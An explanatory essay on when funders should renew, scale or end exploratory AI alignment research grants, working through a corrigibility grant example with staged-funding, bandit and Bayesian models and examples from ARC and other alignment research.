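# When to renew, scale or end exploratory alignment research grants

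## What a continuation decision is, and why exploratory alignment research makes it hard

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, without causing harm. Much of it is experiments on existing models, and some is mathematics and argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Governments, companies and foundations fund much of this work through grants. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project with a coalition of partners. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

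A continuation decision is a funder's choice to renew a grant, enlarge it, redirect it to another question or let it end. Funders make this decision before the grant runs out, and sometimes also at fixed points along the way. It is fairly easy when the grantee is building something to a specification, because anyone can compare the unfinished work with the plan. That comparison is not possible for exploratory grants, which fund research that will probably not succeed and whose method or question is still uncertain.

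Companies that develop new products have long tried to remove this uncertainty at the start. Stage-Gate, which markets a method for managing such projects, says an early "frozen product definition" was a principle of the original version. The team settled what the product was before starting development, because a clear definition sped up the technical work. Conceptual research, whose main outputs are definitions, arguments, theorems and counterexamples, can't start that way, because the definition is often what the grant is meant to produce.

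Suppose a foundation gives $300,000 over two years to a team of two. The team wants to define corrigibility precisely, which is roughly the property of an AI system that does not resist when its operators try to correct it or shut it down. They then want to prove that a system which meets the definition will still meet it after rewriting parts of itself. After reading the proposal and asking around, the foundation's staff judge that there is a 20% chance that this is a sound line, meaning one that would yield a useful result if funded for long enough. A sound line can also be slow, so even if this one is sound, the team might have nothing to show after two years.

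### The parts of a staged grant

The foundation could pay all $300,000 on the first day, or it could divide the money into tranches, which are paid separately and sometimes only if the team meets a condition. Tranches can be very small. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grantees normally receive their money monthly in arrears, and only after submitting a report based on milestones.

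A milestone is a result, event or date that the funder and grantee name in advance as evidence of how the work is going. For the corrigibility team, it might be a written definition by month eight. Grant contracts can tie grantees tightly to their milestones. Under the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions*, a satisfactory report must show "meaningful progress" against them, a grantee who has fallen behind should explain why, and the foundation must approve any change of milestone in writing. Such terms suit a project with a fixed goal better than a conceptual team, which may discover in month three that it has been asking the wrong question.

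A gate is a planned point when the funder makes a continuation decision. The word comes from product development. *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, in the *Encyclopedia of Technology and Innovation Management*, describes four to six stages of work, each followed by a "go/kill" decision by the senior managers who own the resources for the next stage. Stage-Gate also allows two outcomes between go and kill, called hold and recycle. A project can miss a milestone and still pass the gate. If the corrigibility team has no definition at month eight but has proved that the obvious candidates contradict each other, the funder may well want to continue the grant.

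Renewing a grant means continuing to fund the same line of work at roughly the same level. The decision depends only partly on the quality of the research. A US government glossary, *Grant Terminology*, lists the usual grounds for a continuation grant as project performance, compliance with reporting requirements and the availability of funds, which has nothing to do with the grantee. Scaling means raising the level of funding, say from $150,000 a year to $1 million, because the funder thinks the work can use more people or more computing power.

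A kill criterion is a condition and a date, set in advance, that together end the grant. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, offers a template: if by a certain date I have or haven't reached a certain state, I'll quit (reported in Drake, *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit*). A tie-off grant is a final grant that gives the grantee time to wind down or find other money. The Ford Foundation (2024) used the label for a one-year, $200,000 grant of core support to a civic research centre at Tufts University. *210 Goodbyes* (2018), an S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation essay that draws on about 210 final grants, describes keeping the money flexible so that grantees can spend it on whatever most helps the transition.

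Exploratory grantees may not get a tie-off grant. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* reports that when the MacArthur Foundation wound down some of its programmes, it planned tie-off grants over several years for groups it had supported for a long time. It was more likely to simply end support for early-stage work or a single specific proposal, reasoning that those grantees would not face "catastrophic disruption". The corrigibility grant is both early-stage and a single proposal, but its team of two has no other funder, so ending the grant would disrupt their work almost completely.

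### Why paying in stages has value

Suppose the foundation pays $100,000 now, enough for eight months of research, and holds back the other $200,000. The payment also buys the foundation the right, but not the obligation, to fund the rest. Economists call this a real option, and they have used the idea to study public research funding. For example, *Real Options Approach to SBIR Program* (2021) examines a program through which eleven US federal agencies fund research at small firms in two phases.

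To see what the right is worth, suppose the foundation would pay up to $1.2 million for the definition and theorem, and assume for simplicity that a sound line of research would deliver both within the $300,000. A 20% chance of $1.2 million is worth $240,000, so the grant looks like a bad buy if the foundation has to commit all $300,000 at the start. The table shows what happens if it adds a gate at month eight, with reviewers of varying quality.

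| How the foundation decides | Average outlay | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, whole grant committed at the start | $300,000 | $240,000 | −$60,000 |
| Reviewers always tell sound from unsound | $140,000 | $240,000 | +$100,000 |
| Reviewers pass 80% of sound lines and 30% of unsound ones | $180,000 | $192,000 | +$12,000 |
| Reviewers toss a coin | $200,000 | $120,000 | −$80,000 |

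With perfect reviewers, the foundation always spends the first $100,000 but spends the other $200,000 only in the one case in five where there is something to find. That turns a loss into a gain, even though the research is no more promising than before. If the reviewers make mistakes, most of the gain disappears. If they know nothing, the gate does harm, because the foundation pays for the first stage every time and then ends half of the sound lines of research.

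Weitzman, Newey and Rabin made this argument in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, about liquid fuel from coal, which the US government was considering subsidising on a large scale. They wrote that the question was whether the fuel looked "good enough now to make taking a further look worth while", rather than a single yes-or-no choice. In their base case, with a $10 billion development programme, it made sense to carry on even if coal liquids looked likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil, because the government could drop the project if costs stayed high. They also anticipated the complaint that money spent on an abandoned project is wasted, and answered that the project was worth starting because it could be abandoned.

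*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) sets out the general theory behind that estimate. In its main model, costs add up stage by stage, benefits come only at the end, and the funder can stop at any point. A funder should therefore tolerate a lower expected benefit when the benefit is more uncertain, because the next stage is more likely to bring very good news.

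Staged funding, in which a foundation pays a little, looks at the results and decides whether to continue, may be a poor fit for exploratory alignment research, even though the research is highly uncertain. Roberts and Weitzman assume that uncertainty about the benefit falls in a regular way as the remaining cost falls, and they say they have nothing to offer where it doesn't. A pilot plant for synthetic fuel produces a cost per barrel even when the figure is disappointing, but eight months of thinking about corrigibility may leave the foundation knowing about as much as it did at the start.

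Public research funders seldom manage their grants this actively. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) contrasts the usual practice, in which staff make a grant and then mostly leave it alone, with that of ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, whose staff can end a project or shrink or expand its budget and timeline. According to the National Academies, the law gives ARPA-E's programme directors both the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. To do this, they need expectations clear enough to judge whether a project has met them.

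### What the funder can and cannot see

Conceptual alignment work produces results rarely and late. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical safety proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described past progress in understanding agency as "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems". Researchers in the area are often just as frank. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus, describes its programme as a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail". So nearly every unsound line of research, and many sound ones, would give the foundation no result in eight months. How far this should lower the foundation's 20% estimate depends on how quickly sound lines tend to produce something.

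When a result does arrive, people may not agree on whether it is good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In normal science, they run experiments, test predictions or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about it, and Carlsmith believes humanity has a much weaker record of reaching consensus that way.

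The corrigibility grant has parts on both sides of this division. Mathematicians can check the theorem, but it takes judgement to decide whether the definition captures what anyone meant by corrigibility, and a correct theorem about the wrong definition may be worth nothing. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also notes that frontier models now do research mathematics, and gives the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture as an example. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of what the foundation is paying two people for is the choice of definition, which is hard to check.

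In other fields, outcomes eventually settle such disputes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026) point out that alignment researchers can't observe the outcome they ultimately care about, whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, so they have to work from proxies such as tests on weaker models. They separate crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They are especially worried about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing, which is more or less what a funder does in a continuation decision.

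The team knows a lot that the foundation doesn't. Open Philanthropy warned in its call for conceptual proposals that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". That warning was about choosing grants, and by month eight the gap has probably widened. The two researchers know which lemmas failed and which version of the definition they dropped without telling anyone. *A Comparison of Milestone-Based and Buyout Options Contracts for Coordinating R&D Partnerships* models a related problem, in which partners can observe each other's investment but can't verify it, meaning they couldn't prove it to an outsider. The foundation is in a worse position, because it can see that two people spent eight months on the problem but can't easily see whether they used the time well.

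The funder could ask the researchers whether to continue, but they live on the grant. Most of a $150,000 annual grant for two people is salary, and an independent team may have no university post to fall back on. The people best able to judge that a line of research is no longer worth pursuing would lose their income by saying so. This matters even if they are honest, because anyone who has spent eight months on an idea can find reasons to think it needs another eight.

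### The two errors

When deciding whether to continue a grant, a funder can end a sound line of research or continue an unsound one. Bowkis and colleagues find both mistakes in the history of science, where whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas and put enormous effort into hypotheses that led nowhere. Their example of the second mistake is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled.

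In the corrigibility case, the foundation has already spent the first $100,000 by month eight, so only the remaining $200,000 matters to the decision. If the foundation ends a sound line, it saves $200,000 but gives up a result worth $1.2 million, a net loss of $1 million. If it continues an unsound line, it loses $200,000. Since the first mistake costs five times as much as the second, the foundation should pay the second tranche as long as it thinks the line has more than a one in six chance (about 17%) of being sound.

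The grant started at 20%, so even modestly bad news would put it below the bar. Neither ending all such grants nor continuing them all looks clearly better. Of ten grants like this one, about two would be sound and eight unsound. Ending all ten at month eight would forgo about $2 million, and continuing all ten would waste $1.6 million. The answer also depends heavily on the $1.2 million, which is the least certain number in the example. If the foundation valued the result at $800,000, the bar would rise to 25%, and the team would need some positive evidence to pass the gate.

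These sums leave out some of the losses from a wrong decision. When a funder ends a sound line of research, the team usually scatters, and a later funder who wants to restart the work has to pay again for much of what the team had learned. But somebody else might have found the same result, perhaps with the help of an AI system, in which case the only loss is the delay. When a funder continues an unsound line, two capable people spend another sixteen months on it. Duke's complaint that people who stick with the wrong thing miss whatever would have got them further applies to these researchers as much as to the money.

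A funder will also find it much easier to learn that it continued an unsound line of research than that it ended a sound one. The unsound line eventually produces a final report with little in it, but when a sound line is ended, the theorem stays unproved and probably nobody finds out that it was within reach. A foundation reviewing its old grants will therefore see plenty of money spent on lines that failed and hardly any sound lines that it cut off, whatever the true proportions were.

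## What a funder should believe when no results have come

By month eight, the corrigibility team has produced no definition or theorem. The foundation should lower its 20% estimate that the line of research is sound, by an amount that depends on how quickly sound lines of research tend to produce results.

Suppose that a sound line produces results at random moments but at a steady average rate of λ a year, and that an unsound line never produces any. If λ is 0.5, a sound line yields a result every two years on average, though any particular wait might be two months or six years. The chance that a sound line has produced nothing after t years is e^(−λt), which is 61% for one year at λ = 0.5.

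Now imagine 1,000 grants like this one, 200 of them sound and 800 unsound. After a year, 79 of the sound ones have a result. The silent grants are the other 121 sound ones and all 800 unsound ones, so a silent grant has a 121 in 921 chance of being sound, or 13%. The same count works for any starting chance p0 and any length of silence t:

p(t) = p0·e^(−λt) / (p0·e^(−λt) + 1 − p0)

The numerator is the share of grants that are sound but have not yet produced results, and the denominator adds the unsound ones. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) uses the same expression for an investor who funds a single research project without knowing whether it can succeed. Its examples include research foundations deciding whether to renew grants.

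| Time without a result | Slow theoretical work (λ = 0.5) | Fast empirical work (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| 8 months | 15% | 6% |
| 1 year | 13% | 3% |
| 3 years | 5% | under 0.1% |

A first-year report with no results is weak evidence against the theorists but very strong evidence against a team that runs experiments on existing models. A funder who gives both kinds of team the same amount of time will either drop the theorists too early or fund the experimenters for too long. The arithmetic is easier in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a lack of results halves the odds every 1.4 years at λ = 0.5, or every four months at λ = 2.

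The t in the formula measures work, not calendar time. If the two researchers spent half their hours on other projects, eight months without results count as four. Bergemann and Hege point out that when an entrepreneur diverts the money, nobody learns anything about the project, and the entrepreneur can ask for another round. Other teams' lack of results can count too. If three teams work on lines of research that are either all sound or all unsound, two years without results from each count as six, which would take the 20% down to about 1%. Alignment teams are seldom that alike, though. Two groups trying to define corrigibility may well be trying different definitions.

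Results also take time to appear, because someone has to write up a proof and check it. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a funding agency whose investments pay off only after a fixed lag, so a lack of results carries no information until the lag has passed. With a lag of six months, the foundation at month eight has evidence about only the first two months of work. Its belief should be 19%, not 15%, which puts it above rather than below the one-in-six bar that the foundation worked out for paying the second tranche.

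### When silence should end the grant

That bar was based on the assumption that a sound line of research would produce a result before the money ran out. At λ = 0.5, such a line has only a 49% chance of producing one in the remaining sixteen months, so the funder needs to recalculate the bar.

Bergemann and Hege show that when a project ends with its first success, the funder should keep paying as long as the expected value of the next bit of work covers its cost. The corrigibility grant costs $150,000 a year. At λ = 0.5, a sound line produces half a result a year on average, which is worth $600,000 if a result is worth $1.2 million. The foundation should therefore pay only while it thinks the line has at least a 25% chance of being sound. It started at 20%, so on these numbers it should never have made the grant. At λ = 2, the threshold would be about 6%, and the foundation's estimate would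 fall to that level after almost exactly eight months without a result.

This rule doesn't depend on the funder's patience. Patience matters a great deal, though, if a first success opens the way to more. Economists have a standard model for that case, the exponential bandit, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player has two arms to pull. One pays a known, steady amount. The other is either good and pays lump sums at random moments, or bad and never pays. The player can only find out which by pulling it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, a 2003 draft by Cripps, Keller and Rady, lists "a crucial proof in a paper" among the kinds of news the model describes.

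In the published version, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, are mainly interested in several players who watch each other and are tempted to let the others do the experimenting. A funder deciding alone needs only the simplest case. Keller and colleagues give a cut-off for N players who cooperate, and with N = 1 it becomes

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

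p* is the belief at which the player should give up on the risky arm for good. The safe payoff s is what the same money would achieve each year if the funder spent it on something dependable. The risky payoff g is what a sound line achieves each year on average, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the value of one result. The discount rate r is how much less the funder values a payoff for each year of waiting, and μ (mu) is r divided by λ. A low μ means the funder is patient relative to the time a sound line needs.

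The formula comes from comparing what the funder gives up by continuing a little longer with what it might learn. The funder gives up s − gp a year, the safe payoff minus the average payoff of a line with a chance p of being sound. In return, it discovers at a rate of λp a year that the line is sound. That discovery would raise its yearly payoff from s to g from then on, a gain worth (g − s)/r. Setting s − gp equal to λp(g − s)/r and solving for p gives p*.

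With s = 1, g = 10 and λ = 0.5, $150,000 a year could instead do $150,000 worth of good somewhere safe, and a sound line produces a result worth $3 million about every two years. The $3 million is much more generous than the $1.2 million used so far. The last column of the table gives the share of sound lines that would still have produced no result when the funder stopped.

| Funder | Stops at p* | Silent years, starting from 20% | Sound lines ended |
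|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores future learning | 0.10 | 1.6 | 44% |
| r = 0.5 | 0.053 | 3.0 | 22% |
| r = 0.1 | 0.018 | 5.2 | 7% |

A funder who looks only at the current payoff stops when p falls to s/g, while one who also considers future learning continues for longer, because it could use a result to decide where to put its money for years afterwards. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that even the best rule ends some sound lines of research, so a funder who has never ended a good project has probably been paying for many bad ones.

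An alignment funder may have a special reason to use a high r. If powerful AI systems could arrive in any given year and make the research question irrelevant, that yearly risk counts toward r just as impatience does. Two funders who put the risk at about 10% and nearer 40% a year can therefore agree on everything about the corrigibility team and still disagree by two years about when to stop funding it.

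The bigger disagreement is over what happens after a success. In the earlier example, with $1.2 million a result, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the bar is 25% if the foundation wants only the first theorem. If a sound line would keep producing results of the same value indefinitely, the bar drops to about 5%, and the foundation should fund the team through three years without results. Grantees will prefer the second assumption, and it may be right for a good definition of corrigibility, since other people could build on it. The foundation can test the assumption by asking what it would fund next if the theorem arrived tomorrow. If nobody has an answer, it should use the 25% bar.

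A funder can also pay part of a grant instead of paying in full or stopping. In the model of Klein and colleagues, a funding agency does best by letting its spending rise and fall when results lag behind funding. If it pays at the full rate while earlier work is still coming in, it may be paying for a result it already has. For the corrigibility team, that might mean a small bridging payment while a colleague checks a draft proof, then the rest of the tranche if the proof has a flaw that can be fixed.

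People probably don't arrive at these thresholds by judgement alone. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, had people play the single-player exponential bandit in a laboratory. Subjects responded in the right direction to changes in the prior, the safe payoff and the discount factor, but they reacted too weakly to the prior and the safe payoff, and typically explored less than is optimal in theory. Their impatience may not carry over to foundation staff, however, because the subjects had no grantee to disappoint.

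### When nobody knows how fast a sound line moves

So far λ has been a known number. In practice, the foundation doesn't know whether the right idea could solve corrigibility within months or whether the problem will take a decade. Suppose it puts the chance that the line of research is sound and fast (λ = 2) at 10%, sound and slow (λ = 0.25) at 10%, and unsound at 80%. The overall chance of soundness is still 20%.

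| Silent years | Sound and fast | Sound and slow | Unsound | Chance of a result in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 8.7% | 89.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 7.0% | 92.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 1.0% |

A lack of results quickly makes the fast case unlikely but barely lowers the probability of the slow one. After two years without results, the line still has a 7% chance of being sound, but 97% of that chance comes from the slow case. The chance of a result in the next year has fallen much further, from about 11% to under 2%. At $150,000 a year, the foundation started out paying roughly $1.4 million per expected result. If it renews after two years without results, it will be paying about $8.6 million.

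At this point, a team is likely to say that it is nearly there. The claim is believable, because a team on a sound but slow line of research would also have gone two years without results. The team may have seen evidence against the claim, but Bergemann and Hege note that researchers may withhold bad signals, either from overconfidence or because they want the search to continue.

But a team's feeling that it is close is a weak reason to renew. At the start, the average wait for a result from a sound line was a little over two years. After two years without a result, it is nearly four, because the quicker lines have already produced results and are no longer counted. If results arrive at a steady rate, the two years already spent have brought the result no closer. Even if the foundation learned that the line was sound, the chance of a result within the year would be only 22% in the slow case.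 A team that is close ought to be able to show something that a team on an unsound line couldn't, such as a proof with one identified gap, and the foundation should fund that rather than the feeling of being close.

General rules for estimating unknown rates can give much more optimistic forecasts. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) adapts an old formula for estimating how likely an event is from how often it has happened before. If something has not happened in two years, the adapted formula gives it a one in three chance of happening in the next year. That is reasonable for an event that is bound to happen eventually, but the formula does not account for the 80% of research lines that will never produce anything, so a funder should not use it on grants.

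A lack of results doesn't tell a funder whether the problem is hard or the approach is bad. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed, to a problem that is equally difficult for all of them. The solver's best policy is never to return to an abandoned approach if the difficulty is known, but to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones if it is unknown.

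Suppose two possible definitions of corrigibility each have a 20% chance of working, and the problem is equally likely to be easy (λ = 2) or hard (λ = 0.25). After a year without results on definition A, its chance falls to 10.3%. The team then spends a year on definition B, also without results. This makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the lack of results on A is weaker evidence against it, and A's chance rises to 10.7%. The change is tiny here, but it grows with the number of approaches that have failed. A foundation that ends a grant should therefore keep its notes, because that line of work may deserve another look if everything the foundation funds instead also produces no results.

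When nobody knows how hard a problem is, a lack of results can also discourage a whole field. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) found that firms racing for an innovation of unknown difficulty grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their spending and may drop out.

In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a researcher has many possible projects, at most one of which works, and can test each one decisively. Suppose the corrigibility team has ten candidate definitions and a 20% chance that one of them is right, so each has a 2% chance. After five have failed, the chance that any of them is right has fallen to 11%, but the chance for each of the remaining five has risen to 2.2%. If the sixth was almost worth trying before, it is worth trying now. Benkert and Letina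 prove that when costs also rise without limit from one project to the next, a search that was worth starting should continue until it succeeds, although it should keep shrinking. They criticise setting an "alarm clock" to end research on time, and warn that persistence that looks stubborn from outside may be a sensible response to past failures.

This is a serious objection to stopping at p*, but it applies only if each failure eliminates something. A team that reports that five definitions each contradict an obvious requirement has narrowed the search. The bandit model is the better guide for a team that reports only that it is still thinking. Even where the objection applies, it would justify a smaller grant after several eliminations, perhaps one researcher for six months, rather than renewal at the same level, because the amount of searching in their model falls towards zero.

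### Where the numbers come from

The assumption of a steady arrival rate has some support in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used data updated in 2020 on notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia. It found that the time to proof closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, which is an arrival rate of about 0.007 a year. AI Impacts warns of several biases, and conjectures that people remember are probably harder than most. Still, the figure shows that silence can be nearly uninformative even when the grant is not a good one. Three years without a proof of such a conjecture would lower a 20% belief that the team's approach is sound to 19.7%, and even a sound approach would have had only about a 2% chance of producing a proof in that time.

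There is now less reason to expect theorems to keep arriving at a steady rate. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying levels of autonomy, solved over half of the research-level problems in a test called First Proof. If better tools raised the arrival rate of the slow line from 0.25 to 2 after two silent years, the chance of a result in the third year would be about 6% instead of under 2%. That could justify continuing, but it could equally justify ending the grant and coming back in a year, when the same proof might cost a fraction as much. Any further silence would also be strong evidence against the line, because a sound one should now produce results sooner. Faster proofs won't help much if the team is stuck on choosing the definition, unless the tools speed up that work too.

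For most exploratory grants nobody has data like this, and the grantee is best placed to guess λ. But a team has an incentive to suggest before the grant that results will come quickly, and to say after a year without any that the work was always going to be slow. For a line of research that starts at 20%, a year without results lowers the probability to 3% if λ is 2, but only to 16% if λ is 0.25. The foundation can protect itself by getting the team's estimate of λ and the review dates in writing before the first payment, and by asking someone outside the team for a second estimate.

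A team that argues for a lower λ is asking the foundation to count its lack of results less heavily against it. Funders tend to overlook that the team is also admitting that each year of funding buys less. For example, if the foundation hopes for only one result, worth $1.2 million, a line at λ = 0.25 has to be at least 50% likely to be sound before $150,000 a year makes sense.

The model also assumes that a single success proves the line is sound. Conceptual work rarely provides such proof, since a correct theorem may rest on a useless definition. *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, by Keller and Rady, drops this assumption by letting both kinds of arm produce successes, one more often than the other. Suppose that sound lines produce something that looks like a result 0.5 times a year and unsound ones 0.1 times. A result then multiplies the odds by five, which would raise the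 foundation's estimate from 20% to 56%. A year without results also becomes weaker evidence, lowering the 20% to 14% instead of 13%. If the foundation can't tell good theorems from empty ones, both estimates stay close to 20%.

The formula accounts only for success and silence, and leaves out the partial results that research produces on the way to either, such as lemmas, failed definitions and counterexamples. If a theorem needs three lemmas in a row, the chance of finishing rises as the lemmas are proved, so a funder can infer much less from early silence about the theorem than a steady rate would imply. How far any of these findings should move the odds depends on how much more likely it is to come from a sound line of research than from an unsound one. At month eight, a proof that the obvious definitions contradict each other may be the only evidence the foundation has, and p(t) gives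 it no weight.

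## What counts as evidence of progress in conceptual research

Suppose the corrigibility team publishes a paper in month eight. The more likely a team on an unsound line of research would have been to publish one too, the less the paper should raise the foundation's 20% estimate. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing its probability if the line is sound by its probability if the line is unsound.

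Suppose the foundation expects 80% of sound lines and 60% of unsound ones to lead to a paper by month eight. Out of 1,000 such grants, 160 of the 200 sound lines and 480 of the 800 unsound ones would have a paper. A line with a paper would have a 160 in 640 chance of being sound, or 25%.

The foundation could instead ask for someone outside the team to confirm a prediction the team made in advance from its theory. If half of sound lines of research and 5% of unsound ones would pass this test, 100 of 200 sound lines and 40 of 800 unsound ones would pass. A pass would then raise the estimated chance that a line is sound from 20% to 71%.

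| Milestone | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Ratio if met | Belief if met | Belief if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% | 11% |
| An outsider confirms an advance prediction | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% |

Missing either milestone lowers the estimate by about the same amount, but meeting the second raises it far more than meeting the first. However, if the foundation ended every grant that missed its milestone, it would end 100 of the 200 sound lines under the second milestone, compared with 40 under the first.

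These percentages are judgements, and the harder one to make is how often an unsound line of research would pass. People tend to ask whether a good team would have published by now, but forget to ask whether a team that was getting nowhere would have too. The chance that an unsound line produces a paper should rise as AI systems make papers easier to write. If it were 75% instead of 60%, a paper would raise the estimated chance that the line is sound only from 20% to 21%.

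A funder also should not count similar evidence several times. Three papers would bring the estimate to 37% if each were independent evidence, but a team that writes easily will probably produce three papers on either kind of research line.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A gate requires staff time, reviewers' fees and weeks of preparation by the team. It can be worth this only if at least one possible outcome would change what the funder does. The table shows the most the foundation should pay for each gate before it decides on the second tranche of $200,000. As in the first version of the example, a sound line of research produces its result before the money runs out.

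| Value of a result | Belief needed to continue | Worth of the paper gate | Worth of the prediction gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10% | nothing | nothing |
| $1.2 million | 17% | $24,000 | $52,000 |
| $700,000 | 29% | nothing | $42,000 |

At $2 million, the foundation would continue even after a miss, because 11% and 12% are both above the threshold. At $700,000, it would stop even after a paper, because 25% is too low. In the middle case, the foundation would gain $40,000 on average by always paying the second tranche, $64,000 by paying only after a paper, and $92,000 by paying only after a confirmed prediction.

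Before the grant starts, a funder can check whether a milestone would affect its decision by writing down what it would do if the grantee met the milestone and what it would do if the grantee missed it. If the two answers are the same, the funder should drop the review tied to that milestone or find a better milestone.

### Kinds of evidence

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables. It proves that, under certain conditions, one agent can express its variables in terms of the other's, which would help anyone hoping to find human concepts inside an AI system. The proof doesn't show that the useful concepts can be distinguished from everything else that meets the conditions. Robert Adragna, a research fellow who has worked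 with the idea, points out that any dataset seems to contain a massive number of such variables. All the dogs in a collection have something in common, but so do the dogs in every subset of it, and a collection of 20 dogs has over a million subsets.

Counterexamples are often easier to check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wanted to state precisely that a good explanation of a neural network should let an algorithm estimate the network's average output. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) explains that the first version allowed the "explanation" to simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring accurate estimates across randomly chosen versions of the question. The counterexample ruled out one wording but did not settle whether the underlying idea was right.

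When other researchers adopt a definition, they have at least found it useful to think with, though it may still describe a problem that nobody knows how to work on. ARC named the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is getting a model to report what it knows when its outputs don't reflect it. The name stuck, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists ELK as a separate, related topic. But *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visitor who thought ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

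Wide adoption can also be too strict a test of progress. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report, fund manager Adam Gleave explained a $60,000 grant that would partly pay for work on formalising goal-directedness. He doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but expected the attempts to expose hidden assumptions and lead to a more precise taxonomy.

Researchers can also make progress by splitting a vague question into parts that they can test. John Wentworth did this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions soon wipe out almost everything about the individual molecules, and anyone predicting the gas needs only its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. The hypothesis is that most of the world is like this. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) separates three claims and suggests a type of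 experiment for each:

- Most physical systems have short summaries that contain everything relevant far away. A detailed simulation could show whether they do.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use. Researchers could check whether they recognise the summaries that come out of a simulation.
- Many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. Researchers could train a model in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside it.

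When researchers list the claims their project depends on, a funder can see which one would make the project fail if it were false. But a capable person can write such a list for an unsound line of research too, so the list is weak evidence of progress until somebody tests one of the claims. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the informal idea that striking coincidences in mathematics have reasons behind them into a formal conjecture, which is also weak evidence until somebody tests it.

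An advance prediction is strong evidence only if it could easily have failed and bears on the theory. In a 2016 essay, before transformers existed, Paul Christiano wrote that it was plausible that large neural networks, combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, could reach human-level cognition through reinforcement learning. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he thinks that the essay describes 2026 well. It probably does, but he is judging his own essay, and a claim that something is "plausible" is hard to get wrong. The prediction was also about what AI would look like, so it supports his judgement on that more than it supports ARC's theory, which he now leads.

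Use by independent researchers is harder for a team to arrange, but a funder should look at what they used the work for. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) gives formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, but it also criticises his progress, his methods and the work's relevance to alignment. A funder who only counted citations would record both the proofs and the criticism as a success.

A proved obstacle can save years of work. Most cryptographers believe that any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from watching what it does. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that analysing a finished network would then be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the network as it trains. The obstacle doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles networks this way. A team can also keep changing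 its plan to avoid each new obstacle, so a funder should ask what kind of obstacle would make the team give up.

### ARC's test of beating random sampling

ARC works on heuristic arguments, which are estimates based on the structure of a calculation rather than a full proof. They often involve assuming that two quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC hopes to use them to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing.

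In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance. Measuring the chance of all three together would take about 10^18 random inputs. Someone who understood the structure could measure each condition separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

Before 2025, ARC had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether its methods were good enough, so a funder would have had little basis for deciding whether to renew, scale or end a grant. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC researchers, reports that in experiments on small language models, methods that used the model's internals beat plain random sampling but did worse than the best black-box methods.

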